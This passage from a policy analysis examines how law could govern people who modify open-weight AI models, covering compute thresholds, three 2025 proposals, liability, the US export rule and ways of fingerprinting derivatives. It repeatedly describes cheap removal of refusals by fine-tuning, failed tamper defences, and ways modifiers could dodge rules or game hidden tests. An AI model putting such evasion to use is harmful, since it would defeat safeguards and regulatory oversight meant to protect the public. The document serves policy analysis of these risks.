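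Resident evaluators are practical only for companies with large research operations. They could examine a base model, including versions with the safeguards removed, before its release, but no government could place an evaluator with everyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards. A derivative would get its own evaluation only if it came from a company that already had evaluators, or if the final bill provided some other procedure. It is not yet clear whether the draft exempts small or academic developers by name.

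The liability rule could matter more to small releasers because it can be enforced without inspectors. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a published model to run errands online, and a user's copy deletes a stranger's files without being told to. This seems to be the kind of unintended action the sponsors have in mind. If the fine-tuned version legally belongs to the hobbyist, they could owe far more in damages than the few hundred dollars they spent on it. If it still belongs to the original developer, that company is liable for a version it has never seen.

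Neither result is satisfactory when it is unclear whether the fault lies in the base model, the fine-tuning or their interaction. A bill that made "the developer" liable without defining the term for altered models would leave that dispute to the courts. It might also do little about deliberate misuse, as when someone strips a model's safeguards and uses it to break into a company's network, because that person intends the harm.

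None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer, so anyone who modifies a model might have to work out separately how federal law and each state's law apply to them. Congress could still influence the states' definitions. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, where this is consistent with the state law's purposes. If Congress specified how much training makes a fine-tuner a developer, the department would have good reason to recommend the same rule for California.

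## Three proposals for deciding which modifiers carry duties

A law based on a compute threshold does not cover someone who strips a model's safeguards for $200. If legislators lowered the threshold enough to cover that person, they would also cover nearly every hobbyist. Three proposals from 2025 offer other ways to identify risky modifiers. Williams and colleagues, writing in March, would regulate the original developer first, and modifiers only if that proves insufficient. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, would measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. Hacker and Holweg, in an article published online in December, would keep a compute threshold and add a scan for new risks.

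### Original developers first, modifiers later

Williams and colleagues compare three options. Governments can regulate modifiers directly, make original developers reduce the risks from other people's modifications, or pass no new rules and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

Direct regulation lets an authority act against someone who has made a model more dangerous. But it covers a large and varied group of people, many of whom could not afford to comply or would ignore the rules and hope nobody checked. There may also be too few experts to do the safety work properly for all of them.

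Regulating original developers involves far fewer companies, but Williams and colleagues concede that many of the possible measures are impractical for open models. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own online service can vet customers, monitor what they do and cut off their access. A developer can do none of this to people who have downloaded the weights, but it can still test altered versions before release, leave a safety margin for likely changes, and publish what it knows about the model's limits.

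Liability law can deal with risks that nobody foresaw, but only after the harm has happened. A victim may also be unable to prove which developer was careless.

Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a modifier only if two conditions are met. First, the modification must have raised a risk to an unacceptable level or created a new unacceptable risk, or be sufficiently likely to have done so. Second, adding a duty on the modifier to the original developer's duties must meaningfully reduce that risk. For example, if a hundred people have already uploaded stripped copies of a model, a testing duty on the next person to do so would achieve very little.

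A regulator cannot observe either condition directly, so it needs proxies for them. Williams and colleagues sort the possible proxies into five kinds.

| What the criterion describes | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier | Number of employees, or control of the weights | Size is a poor guide to risk |
| The modification | Compute, money or data used | Cheap changes escape, and a modifier can stop just below the line |
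| The modified model | Marked improvement on standard tests | Somebody has to test the model, after the change |
| The original model | Compute used to train it | Ignores what the modifier did |
| The original developer | Permits extensive fine-tuning | May push developers to forbid modification |

One criterion they list, the compute-equivalent gain, suggests why a share of compute can mislead. This is the extra training compute that would have improved the original model as much as the modification did. In the research that Williams and colleagues cite, most techniques for improving a finished model had the same effect as a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and many had the same effect as a more than twentyfold increase, although they cost relatively little. A fivefold increase means adding four times the original compute, or 12 times what the European criterion requires.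 However, some of these techniques, such as better prompts, don't change the weights, and Williams and colleagues say the measure is difficult to interpret.

A modifier who meets the criteria could have to register, update the documentation, test the model, repair damaged safeguards, report incidents or adopt internal policies, such as one on copyright. The duties should be proportionate to the change. A modifier might meet a testing duty by showing that the original developer's safety case still covers the new version. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

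Williams and colleagues recommend that governments first issue voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, before imposing any binding duties on modifiers. When governments regulate original developers, they should require those developers to consider in their risk assessments how others might modify the model. Meanwhile, when harms come to light, officials should investigate whether modified models caused them, and regulate modifiers if they find enough such cases.

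This plan's main weakness is the evidence its last step requires. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models, possibly because harm is hard to trace to a modification. A good deal of harm could therefore occur before officials had grounds to act.

### Which modifiers they would eventually regulate

For that last step, Williams and colleagues sketch a test that starts with the original model. If that model is not regulated, the modifier has no duties. If it is, the test covers modifiers who intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way. It also covers those who have other reasons to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

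They suggest that the compute figure might start at 10 per cent of the threshold for regulating original developers. If that threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the figure would be 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.1 million at the price assumed earlier.

A covered modifier would have to register and then show either that the risk is still acceptable or that new safeguards address it. Williams and colleagues would consider an exemption if the original developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed. Such an exemption would help small releasers a good deal, because one company's tests could spare thousands of people from running their own.

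This approach works well when someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards, however little that costs, because they know what they are doing. It works less well for accidents. A hobbyist whose harmless training data happens to weaken a model's refusals has not knowingly altered the safeguards, and so has no duties. Testing the model would give the hobbyist that knowledge and the resulting duties, so the approach gives hobbyists a reason not to test.

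The requirement that the original model be regulated also leaves a gap. Kimi K2.5 probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. If only models above that threshold were regulated, Cursor would have no duties for Composer 2, even though that model's estimated total training compute is more than twice the threshold.

### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

Other industries already regulate people who change someone else's product. In Europe and the United States, nobody can use an aircraft commercially without a design certificate. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to save fuel needs a supplemental certificate and must test how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter requirements, and a fundamental redesign may need a new design certificate.

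Makers of generic drugs must show that their version is equivalent to the original. In the United States, this includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and Britain, a company that changes an approved drug only has to notify regulators if the change is minor, but needs their approval in advance if it is major.

Williams and colleagues infer that a modifier could show that the altered model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, and that the amount of checking should depend on the effect of the change. Both ideas seem right, but the comparison with aircraft and drugs has limits. Regulators have already approved the original aircraft or drug, whereas a release mandate involves no approval. Williams and colleagues suggest re-approval only where the original model also needed approval, as it would under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. A regulator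 can also check a generic drug's active ingredient in a laboratory, but there is no agreed test of whether two models are equally safe.

Their comparison with food may be more useful for small releasers. EU food businesses must record who supplied a product and whom they supplied it to. A modifier could record the base model and the changes in a few minutes, and an investigator could then trace a fault back through several generations of derivatives.

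### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, but the views are their own. They assume that no objective line separates an altered model from a new one, and propose measuring how much the altered model's behavior differs from the original's.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Evaluators give a model tasks of known difficulty in four broad cognitive domains and estimate its level in each. They then add up the differences between the original and the altered model, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

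distance = sum of |original level − altered level|

Suppose the original model scores 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the altered one scores 4, 4, 3 and 1. The distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1, or 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest difference alone because it includes every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up. A regulator could therefore track a chain of derivatives by comparing each one with the first model. If it compared each only with its immediate parent, a company could make a large change in small steps.

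The distance is the same whether a model improves or gets worse, so it would still be 2 if the altered model had become worse in both domains. The small derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested mostly lost general ability, so a hobbyist could take on a provider's duties by making a model worse.

Removing refusals, however, could leave the capability profile almost unchanged. The attacks in TamperBench made models comply with harmful requests while leaving their general ability mostly intact. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave that to future work. Without it, their preferred measure would miss the removal of refusals, which is the modification that worries regulators most.

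### Comparing answers one by one

The other direct method gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and checks how often they choose the same answer. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get eight out of ten questions right, and each question has four options. They are both right on seven questions and give the same wrong answer on one, so the observed agreement is 0.8. If the models were unrelated, they would both be right 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). They would both be wrong 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and in a third of those cases they would pick the same one of the three wrong options. The expected agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.013, or about 0.653.

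CAPA = (0.8 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

A score of 1 means the answers are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. The two models in the example have the same accuracy and could have the same capability profile, yet their answers differ considerably.

The example uses a simplified version of CAPA, in which each model commits to one answer. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, which anyone can calculate with open weights. This carries more information, but a regulator would need to set the threshold carefully. For example, a model that always gives 70 per cent to the correct option and 10 per cent to each of the other three would score 0 against an exact copy of itself, because the formula puts both observed and expected agreement at 0.52. The regulator would therefore have to find out how the original scored against itself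 before deciding that a modifier had changed anything.

The result also depends on the questions. A test of biology questions could reveal a narrow change that a general test would miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because breadth defines a general-purpose model. But sensitivity in one field seems an advantage for a regulator looking for dangerous changes. Neither method, as they describe it, would show whether a model still refuses a harmful request.

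### Proxies, cost and cheating

Testing every derivative would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, such as the money, compute or data that went into a change, or the number of bits in the case of quantisation. They propose that regulators calibrate these proxies by experiment. For example, researchers would quantise several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure each capability profile, and see whether the number of bits predicts the change. If it does, an uploader would only need to check the number of bits.

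They think regulators could focus on a few popular methods, including adapters, distillation and quantisation. They also warn that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. The same amount of compute can therefore produce very different changes, which is a good reason to doubt that a single compute threshold would suit all kinds of fine-tuning.

Until someone has done these experiments, either the modifier or the regulator has to test the model. Running 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or less than six minutes on one chip at the rate in the Commission's worked example. Even if the chip worked at a twentieth of that rate, testing both models would cost less than $10 in chip time. Paying someone who can set up the tests and interpret the results would probably cost more.

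If the questions were public, a modifier could easily cheat by training the model to keep giving the original's answers to them. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this, but honest modifiers could not check for themselves whether they had duties.

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much change makes a new model. To choose, policymakers would need data that the researchers lacked on how many altered models each possible threshold would include. Leaving the choice to policymakers is reasonable, but it means that nobody could apply the method as it stands.

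### Why developers cannot promise much in advance

Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the system's maker planned and assessed them from the start. A model developer might want a similar arrangement, in which it guarantees that the model's behaviour will stay within known limits as long as fine-tuning does not exceed a certain amount.

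Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that would support such a guarantee and doubt one will appear soon. The effect of fine-tuning on a model depends on the new data, and generally nobody can predict that effect before seeing the data.

This is a problem for Williams and colleagues' suggestion that original developers build in safety margins and publish limits within which modification is safe. A developer can test the modifications it thinks likely and report the results, but it cannot vouch for those it did not test. A limit expressed as an amount of training would give modifiers false confidence.

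### A compute threshold with a risk scan

Under Hacker and Holweg's test, a modifier generally becomes a provider if the modification uses at least a third of the original model's training compute, or if a scan of its likely consequences finds a major risk. A modifier could rebut the result only with extensive evidence. Hacker and Holweg accept that a third may seem high, but think a high threshold is justifiable if the scan catches dangerous changes that use little compute.

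The scan comes from a method that engineers call failure mode and effects analysis. The modifier lists the ways the altered model could fail and ranks them by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are. The modifier also considers everyone a failure could affect. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data would generally raise no major concern, but using news reports that accuse named people of crimes would raise one, because the model might then make false accusations.

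Hacker and Holweg's main example is an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from a forum such as 4chan. If only original developers can be providers, nobody has to assess or reduce the new risk, because the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and the organisation does not count as a provider. The Act's duties for professional users of high-risk systems do not apply either, because a chatbot is not a high-risk system. They conclude that some modifiers must count as providers even if they use little compute, based on recital 109 and an analogy with the Act's rules for modified high-risk systems.

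Under their test the organisation would have to evaluate the model and mitigate its systemic risks. It might well ignore both duties, but the authorities could then act against it, which they could not do under the compute criterion alone.

Hacker and Holweg propose that future legislation give modifiers lighter duties than full providers. A substantial modification would require a proportionate risk evaluation before release. For a minor one, the modifier would carry out the scan, document the change and otherwise be subject to general liability law. Small firms that mainly customise existing models could use templates and follow established codes of conduct.

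### What the scan would catch

The modifier runs the scan, which might take a small releaser an afternoon. The result is harder to predict, because "major risk" has no precise definition. Hacker and Holweg generally treat reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as a substantial modification, since it changes how a model weighs competing aims. Many people use such training to make a model more helpful or polite. They would become providers, whatever the model's size, unless they could produce evidence that the risks had not changed.

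The scan would also miss some accidental damage. Hacker and Holweg recognise that even a little fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways. In experiments, training on school maths problems has weakened models' refusals, but a person reading those problems would find nothing alarming in them. Only a test of the finished model would reveal the damage.

A dishonest modifier could write a reassuring scan, and nobody would read it unless something went wrong. Hacker and Holweg also argue that a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it puts its own name on it, but not if it uses an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". Anyone could avoid that rule by choosing a different name, without changing the risk.

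Their proposal for shared testing is more robust. An evaluator runs the same tests on the base model and the altered model and compares the results. Suppose a chatbot that assesses applicants for car insurance discriminates against some of them. The developer is at fault if the base model gives the same discriminatory answers, and the modifier is at fault if only the altered version does. With open weights, a modifier can run this comparison without the developer's help.

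Hacker and Holweg also want a voluntary repository of unmodified models, so that investigators always have the original to compare with a modified version. If a developer had not deposited its model, a new law could presume that the base model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. A separate voluntary register would record the main features of modified models. The repository would add less for open-weight models, because the originals are normally public already, but it would help if a developer later took the files down. Because the register of modifications would be voluntary, it would tend to cover only careful modifiers.

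### When a modifier is liable for harm

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to write the rules into national law. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products that cause death, injury, damage to consumers' property or loss of their data. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

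Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same thing in the product liability directive as in the AI Act, so that whoever becomes the provider of a modified model also becomes its manufacturer. A company could then answer both questions with one assessment. However, a vague test would have more serious consequences, since a single finding of major risk would bring both regulatory duties and product liability. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so most hobbyists would avoid the product liability.

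The new manufacturer is not liable for a defect unrelated to its modification. Because liability depends on what caused the defect, tests comparing the modified model with the base model are useful evidence. If the base model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modifier alone is liable. If the original manufacturer and the modifier both contributed, a victim can claim the full amount from either. The directive also eases the victim's burden of proof in cases involving machine learning, so a modifier has good reason to keep records of its tests.

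Other harms, such as defamation, fall under national law, which mostly requires people to take reasonable care. Hacker and Holweg point to a 2013 German ruling on Google's search suggestions, one of which had linked the wife of the country's former president to prostitution. The court held that Google had to act once it knew of such a suggestion. By analogy, someone who publishes a fine-tuned model and learns that it defames a real person should at least correct or withdraw it.

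None of these liabilities depends on the size of the business. That is fair to victims, but a student with no assets cannot pay much compensation, and an anonymous uploader may never receive the claim.

### Four modifications under the three proposals

The proposals differ considerably on the kinds of modification that have caused the most trouble elsewhere. The table assumes that regulators would apply Williams and colleagues' sketch to base models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and would use capability profiles when applying Pacchiardi and colleagues' method.

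| Modification | Williams and colleagues | Pacchiardi and colleagues | Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately removing refusals for $200 | Duties, if the base model is regulated | Probably not a new model | Provider |
| Weakening refusals by accident with harmless data | No duties unless the modifier has reason to suspect it | Depends on changes in capability, not refusals | Probably missed |
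| Publishing a good 4-bit copy | No duties | Probably not a new model | Probably not a provider |
| Retraining Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 | No duties, because the base model is below the line | New model if the gains are broad enough | Provider |

Hacker and Holweg's test handles the deliberate cases best, mainly because a modifier can meet it in either of two ways. None of the three proposals reliably catches accidental damage, though this is where a small releaser would be most willing to cooperate. A short standard test of refusals would fill much of that gap, but the regulator would have to provide it and explain which results should concern an uploader.

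### The 2026 dispute over durable safeguards

If modifiers are too numerous to regulate, the alternative is to ask more of the original developer before release. The strictest version would require the developer to prove that the model's safeguards survive modification. In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, set off a public argument relevant to this idea, although the two main texts in that argument do not discuss the idea directly.

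American officials were reportedly considering whether to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter defending open weights on 24 July. The copy on Nvidia's site has 25 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. OpenAI and Google signed after a few days, but Anthropic did not.

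Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement, accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It concedes that the original developer has no control over released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find flaws and build safeguards that one company would miss. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warns that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

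Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the statement, published by Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asks for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He thinks open models may be riskier because developers can't easily apply guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the weights, but he wants to use tests to find out whether they are and whether developers can reduce the risk.

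Amodei doubts two of the signatories' assumptions: that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years.

Critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's position. Masnick (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company has never released an open-weight model, and claims in the rest of his headline that it wants to ban everything that makes such models good. He argues that restrictions would lead developers to build on Chinese models instead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the security argument sound in principle but points out that a well-funded laboratory can handle mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source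 team.

That objection depends on who has to test. Amodei speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would cover hardly any modifiers, but it would also leave out a small laboratory with a very capable model, which fits poorly with Amodei's call to test all such models.

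The tests' assumptions about safeguards matter more. One enforcement option in the June framework would let an agency act if evaluators found that models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards active. This is a sensible way to measure risk for a closed model, but safeguards on published weights last only until somebody removes them. An evaluator who left them in place could therefore pass a model that can be made dangerous for a few hundred dollars.

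Supporters of a durability requirement can argue that one company is better placed to fix a problem at its source than thousands of modifiers are to fix it later. Hacker and Holweg use this reasoning to justify duties on original developers in general. Developers have also been slow to act voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), which compares AI companies, recorded that OpenAI released its gpt-oss models without tamper-resistant safeguards.

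The objection to this requirement is that nobody currently knows how to meet it. Safeguards failed in all 21 models in TamperBench, and the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested failed in every run. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict the effect of unseen data. If they are right, a developer could not prove that its safeguards were durable in general, even if they survived every attack it tried. A strict requirement would therefore amount to a ban on capable open models, which both sides say they oppose.

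It would be more workable to require developers to assume that the safeguards will fail and show what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such testing is compatible with Amodei's proposal, and it meets the signatories' demand for evidence better than an assumption in either direction. It would not cover a modifier who later adds new capabilities.

An American law would also have little power over Moonshot, the Chinese company whose model started the argument. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its own interest.

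## Releasing through intermediaries, and what hosting sites can be asked to do

Moonshot is largely beyond the reach of American law because it is in China. An American company can get a similar result by dividing the training and publishing of a model among several legal entities, none of which alone meets the definition of a developer or provider. This division often happens unplanned, because open models routinely pass from one modifier to the next. A rule that applies to each modifier separately may not cover what they have done together.

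### Four firms in a row

Suppose four unrelated firms work in turn on the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Firm A downloads it, trains it further using 30 per cent of that compute and publishes the result. Firm B does the same to A's version, C to B's and D to C's, each adding the same amount of compute as A. Each firm trains on 4.5 trillion tokens and spends about $250,000. The total compute used to train D's model is 2.2 times the original amount, and the four firms supplied more than half of that total.

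Whether any of them becomes a provider under the EU's one-third rule depends on which model counts as the "original" and whose training counts as the modification.

| Firm | Its own compute, against the first model | Its own compute, against the version it downloaded | All four firms' compute so far, against the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 23% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 19% | 90% |
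| D | 30% | 16% | 120% |

The European Commission compares the compute used for "the modification" with that used for "the original model", but gives no rule for cases where several firms modify a model in turn. The most natural reading treats each firm's training as one modification. On that reading, the last column does not apply and all four firms are below the threshold.

Comparing each firm's added compute with the first model's compute seems the better of the other two readings, because Firm A never became a provider and the first company is still the only provider in the chain. Comparing it with the compute of the version the firm downloaded would let each firm add more than the one before. If ten firms in a row each added just under a third of their parent model's compute, the last model would have almost 18 times the original compute, compared with 4.3 times if each added just under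 a third of the first model's compute.

The last column best shows how far D's model has moved from the documented model. But a rule that added up everyone's compute would be unfair to latecomers. A hobbyist who fine-tuned B's version on 100 million tokens would inherit the earlier 60 per cent and become a provider after less than three hours of chip time.

A legislature could avoid both problems by counting all the compute added since the last version that had a provider, and making a firm responsible only if it had also added a minimum share itself, perhaps 10 per cent. Firm B would then become a provider, and the count would restart from B's model. C would bring the total to 19 per cent of that model's compute and D would bring it to 37.5 per cent, so D would also become a provider. Each modifier would have to publish a running total of compute, which takes one line in a model card.

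Chains of modifications also make it easier for a model to enter the systemic-risk class unnoticed. A single modifier who uses less than a third of the base model's training compute can push the total past 10^25 FLOP only if the base took more than 7.5 × 10^24. Four modifiers who each add 30 per cent of the original base's compute can reach that threshold from a base of about 4.5 × 10^24. The law would presume that the final model posed systemic risk, but no firm would meet the compute criterion for being its provider.

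The Commission has a better answer if the firms split the work on purpose, because a provider can be someone who develops a model or someone who has it developed. If D paid A, B and C to do their parts, D arguably had the whole modification developed, and all 120 per cent counts as D's. Proving this would require contracts or payment records. California's SB 1047 dealt with the problem more directly by treating a group of people acting in concert as one person.

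### Contractors, subsidiaries and sales

A provider that hires a contractor keeps its duties. In one of the Commission's examples, company B develops a model for company A, which then places it on the market, and A is the provider.

It is less clear who the provider is when a laboratory releases a model through a front organisation. Suppose the laboratory trains a model and gives the weights to a new foundation, which uploads them under its own name. The Commission says in its guidance on models built into products that a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available to another company in the EU. By that reasoning, the laboratory became the provider when it handed over the weights.

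If the handover happened outside the EU, the laboratory's position is less certain. The Commission's rule for that situation covers companies that build the model into a product and does not mention a recipient that only uploads the weights. The authorities would probably have to show that the foundation was acting for the laboratory.

A subsidiary that continues training its parent company's model is presumably working on the parent's behalf, so its version remains part of the original model's lifecycle and the parent must keep the documentation current. A spin-off with its own investors and managers is harder to classify. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important clue to who made a modification. This helps when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service, but it doesn't help with open weights, because anyone can download them.

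The difference matters because an independent spin-off can use up to a third of the original compute without becoming a provider. A company could let a team leave, have it fine-tune the published model within that limit, and avoid documenting the result. To decide whether the team is really independent, an authority could ask who paid for the chips, whether the company has a right to the finished model, and whether the same people still work for both. California's revenue test combines the revenue of affiliates, so a large developer cannot qualify as small by moving a model into a subsidiary. If the developer no longer controls a spin-off, however, only the spin-off's own revenue would count.

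Under the AI Act, the seller of a model that is already on the market formally remains its provider, because the buyer neither developed the model nor first placed it on the market. But the seller may no longer have the training records or the staff who understood them, and if it closes down, nobody is left to update the documentation. New York's legislators briefly addressed the problem of sales by passing the seller's duties to the buyer. A simple remedy would be to require anyone who sells a model to hand over its records too.

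### Developers that exclude the EU

Some developers do not supply their models to the EU. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. A company that uses one of these models in a product it sells in the EU therefore becomes the model's provider.

The exclusion counts only if it extends to products intended for the EU market. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images probably does not meet this condition. It withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU, but it lets them use products that others have built with the models. If an American company sold such a product in the EU, Meta would probably still be the provider.

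Where the exclusion does work, it places a heavy burden on a company that may know very little about the model. Someone who modifies a model has to document only the modification, but that limit doesn't apply to a firm that becomes a provider by ignoring an exclusion. A twelve-person company that put an unaltered Hunyuan model into an app would formally have to provide a training summary, which it could not write honestly because it had never seen the data. Its only safe choice would be to use another model, which may be what the Commission intended.

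Someone who only copies the excluded weights to another site fits none of the Commission's categories, because that person has not developed the model, had it developed or built it into a product. The developer is probably not the provider either, because it has excluded the EU. The copy could therefore circulate among European users with nobody responsible for it.

### The American export rule on model weights

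The most detailed attempt to close such gaps was in an export rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule did not control published weights. No published model was known to have used that much compute, and BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

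If a company downloaded a published model, trained it further and kept the result private, BIS exempted the result unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first number as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation uses 2.5 × 10^25.

Under the regulation, the 25 per cent is a share of the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. The threshold therefore depends on the best published model, whichever model the company modified. If matching that model took 4 × 10^26 operations, anyone could add 10^26 operations to any published model without a licence. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) incorrectly describes the 25 per cent as a share of total training operations.

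The same figure exempted closed models trained from scratch with less compute than it would take to match the best open model. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as a scale that floats upwards as developers publish better models. This makes sense for export control, because a spy gains little by stealing a model weaker than one anybody can download. It would not suit a release mandate, because the risk from the best open models is one reason to have such a mandate.

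BIS was much more lenient towards modifiers than the European Commission. For a modified version of Kimi K2.5, the Commission's threshold is a third of the original model's compute, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a twelfth of the BIS threshold. Cursor's Composer 2 added an estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to Kimi K2.5 and would have been exempt from the BIS rule, even if its total compute had been high enough for the rule to apply.

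But the rule was harder to evade than the European criterion, because it applied to the model itself rather than to what one modifier had done. Suppose a published model took 9 × 10^25 operations, and four firms pass it along privately, each adding 10^25. After the third firm's work, the model has 3 × 10^25 additional operations and a total of 1.2 × 10^26, so anyone exporting it would need a licence, however many firms shared the training. If one of the firms published its version, the count would restart, but anyone could then download that version.

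Other clauses dealt with distillation and double counting:

- If more than a tenth of the training operations used private data generated by one model, the exporter had to count the operations spent generating it. If that model's weights were also private, the exporter had to count its training too.
- Fine-tuned variants of a model counted as the same model. A company could not stay below a tenth by having four variants each generate 4 per cent of the data.
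- No training operation counted twice. Two models derived from one base would bring the base into the total only once.

The first of these would have covered the private teacher model that European developers can leave out of their total. The last includes a rule on shared ancestry, which the European guidelines on merging lack.

BIS also anticipated shell companies, so its licence exemption depended on where a company's ultimate parent was headquartered. BIS warned cloud companies that training a model above the threshold for the American subsidiary of a foreign group could be a sign that the weights would leave the country, unless the group came from one of 18 partner countries. A foreign developer that had trained a controlled model on American chips could not avoid the rule by fine-tuning or quantising it on other chips.

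None of this has been tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A year later it had still not formally rescinded the rule, which the law firm Pillsbury points out therefore remained legally in effect. GAO, the congressional watchdog, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

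The department has since used export law against closed models directly. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and switched the models off for everyone. A developer cannot switch off weights it has published. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

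### How a regulator would recognise a derivative

To apply any rule about derivatives, an official has to know which model a release came from. Uploaders often leave out this information, and a company that keeps its weights private may not disclose it, as happened with Composer 2.

Researchers have developed tests for traces of a parent model in another model's weights. The simplest compares the numbers at the same positions in two models of the same shape. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Fine-tuning and quantising change the weights so little that the score stays close to 1. In a test by Bin Adil and Aamir, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

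Another method can still identify a model's parent after much heavier training. It measures how widely the weights are spread in each layer's attention matrices, which relate words to one another. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these measurements form a curve, and a derivative's curve tends to keep the shape of its parent's. Curves from unrelated models typically have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7, while those of a derivative and its parent have a correlation above 0.9.

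*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) suggests why such traces survive training. Every model starts from random numbers, which in the experiments left a fingerprint that was still detectable at every saved stage of training. Models trained on the same data in the same order, but from different random numbers, did not share it.

Bin Adil and Aamir combined four kinds of evidence in modelDNA, a program that identifies the parent of a derived model. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, takes about two minutes and needs no specialised chip. They tested it on 13 derivatives whose makers had documented the parent, and it identified the parent correctly every time. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

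These results are good, but the test was small. The program made no errors in 107 comparisons, but its true false-match rate could still be almost 3 per cent, or perhaps higher because the comparisons were not independent. It got 13 correct answers out of 13, but its true detection rate could be as low as 79 per cent. Even at a false-match rate of 1 per cent, an agency that checked 10,000 unrelated uploads against one base model would wrongly link about 100 of them to it. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake their program could make, so it gives no firm answer when the evidence is middling.

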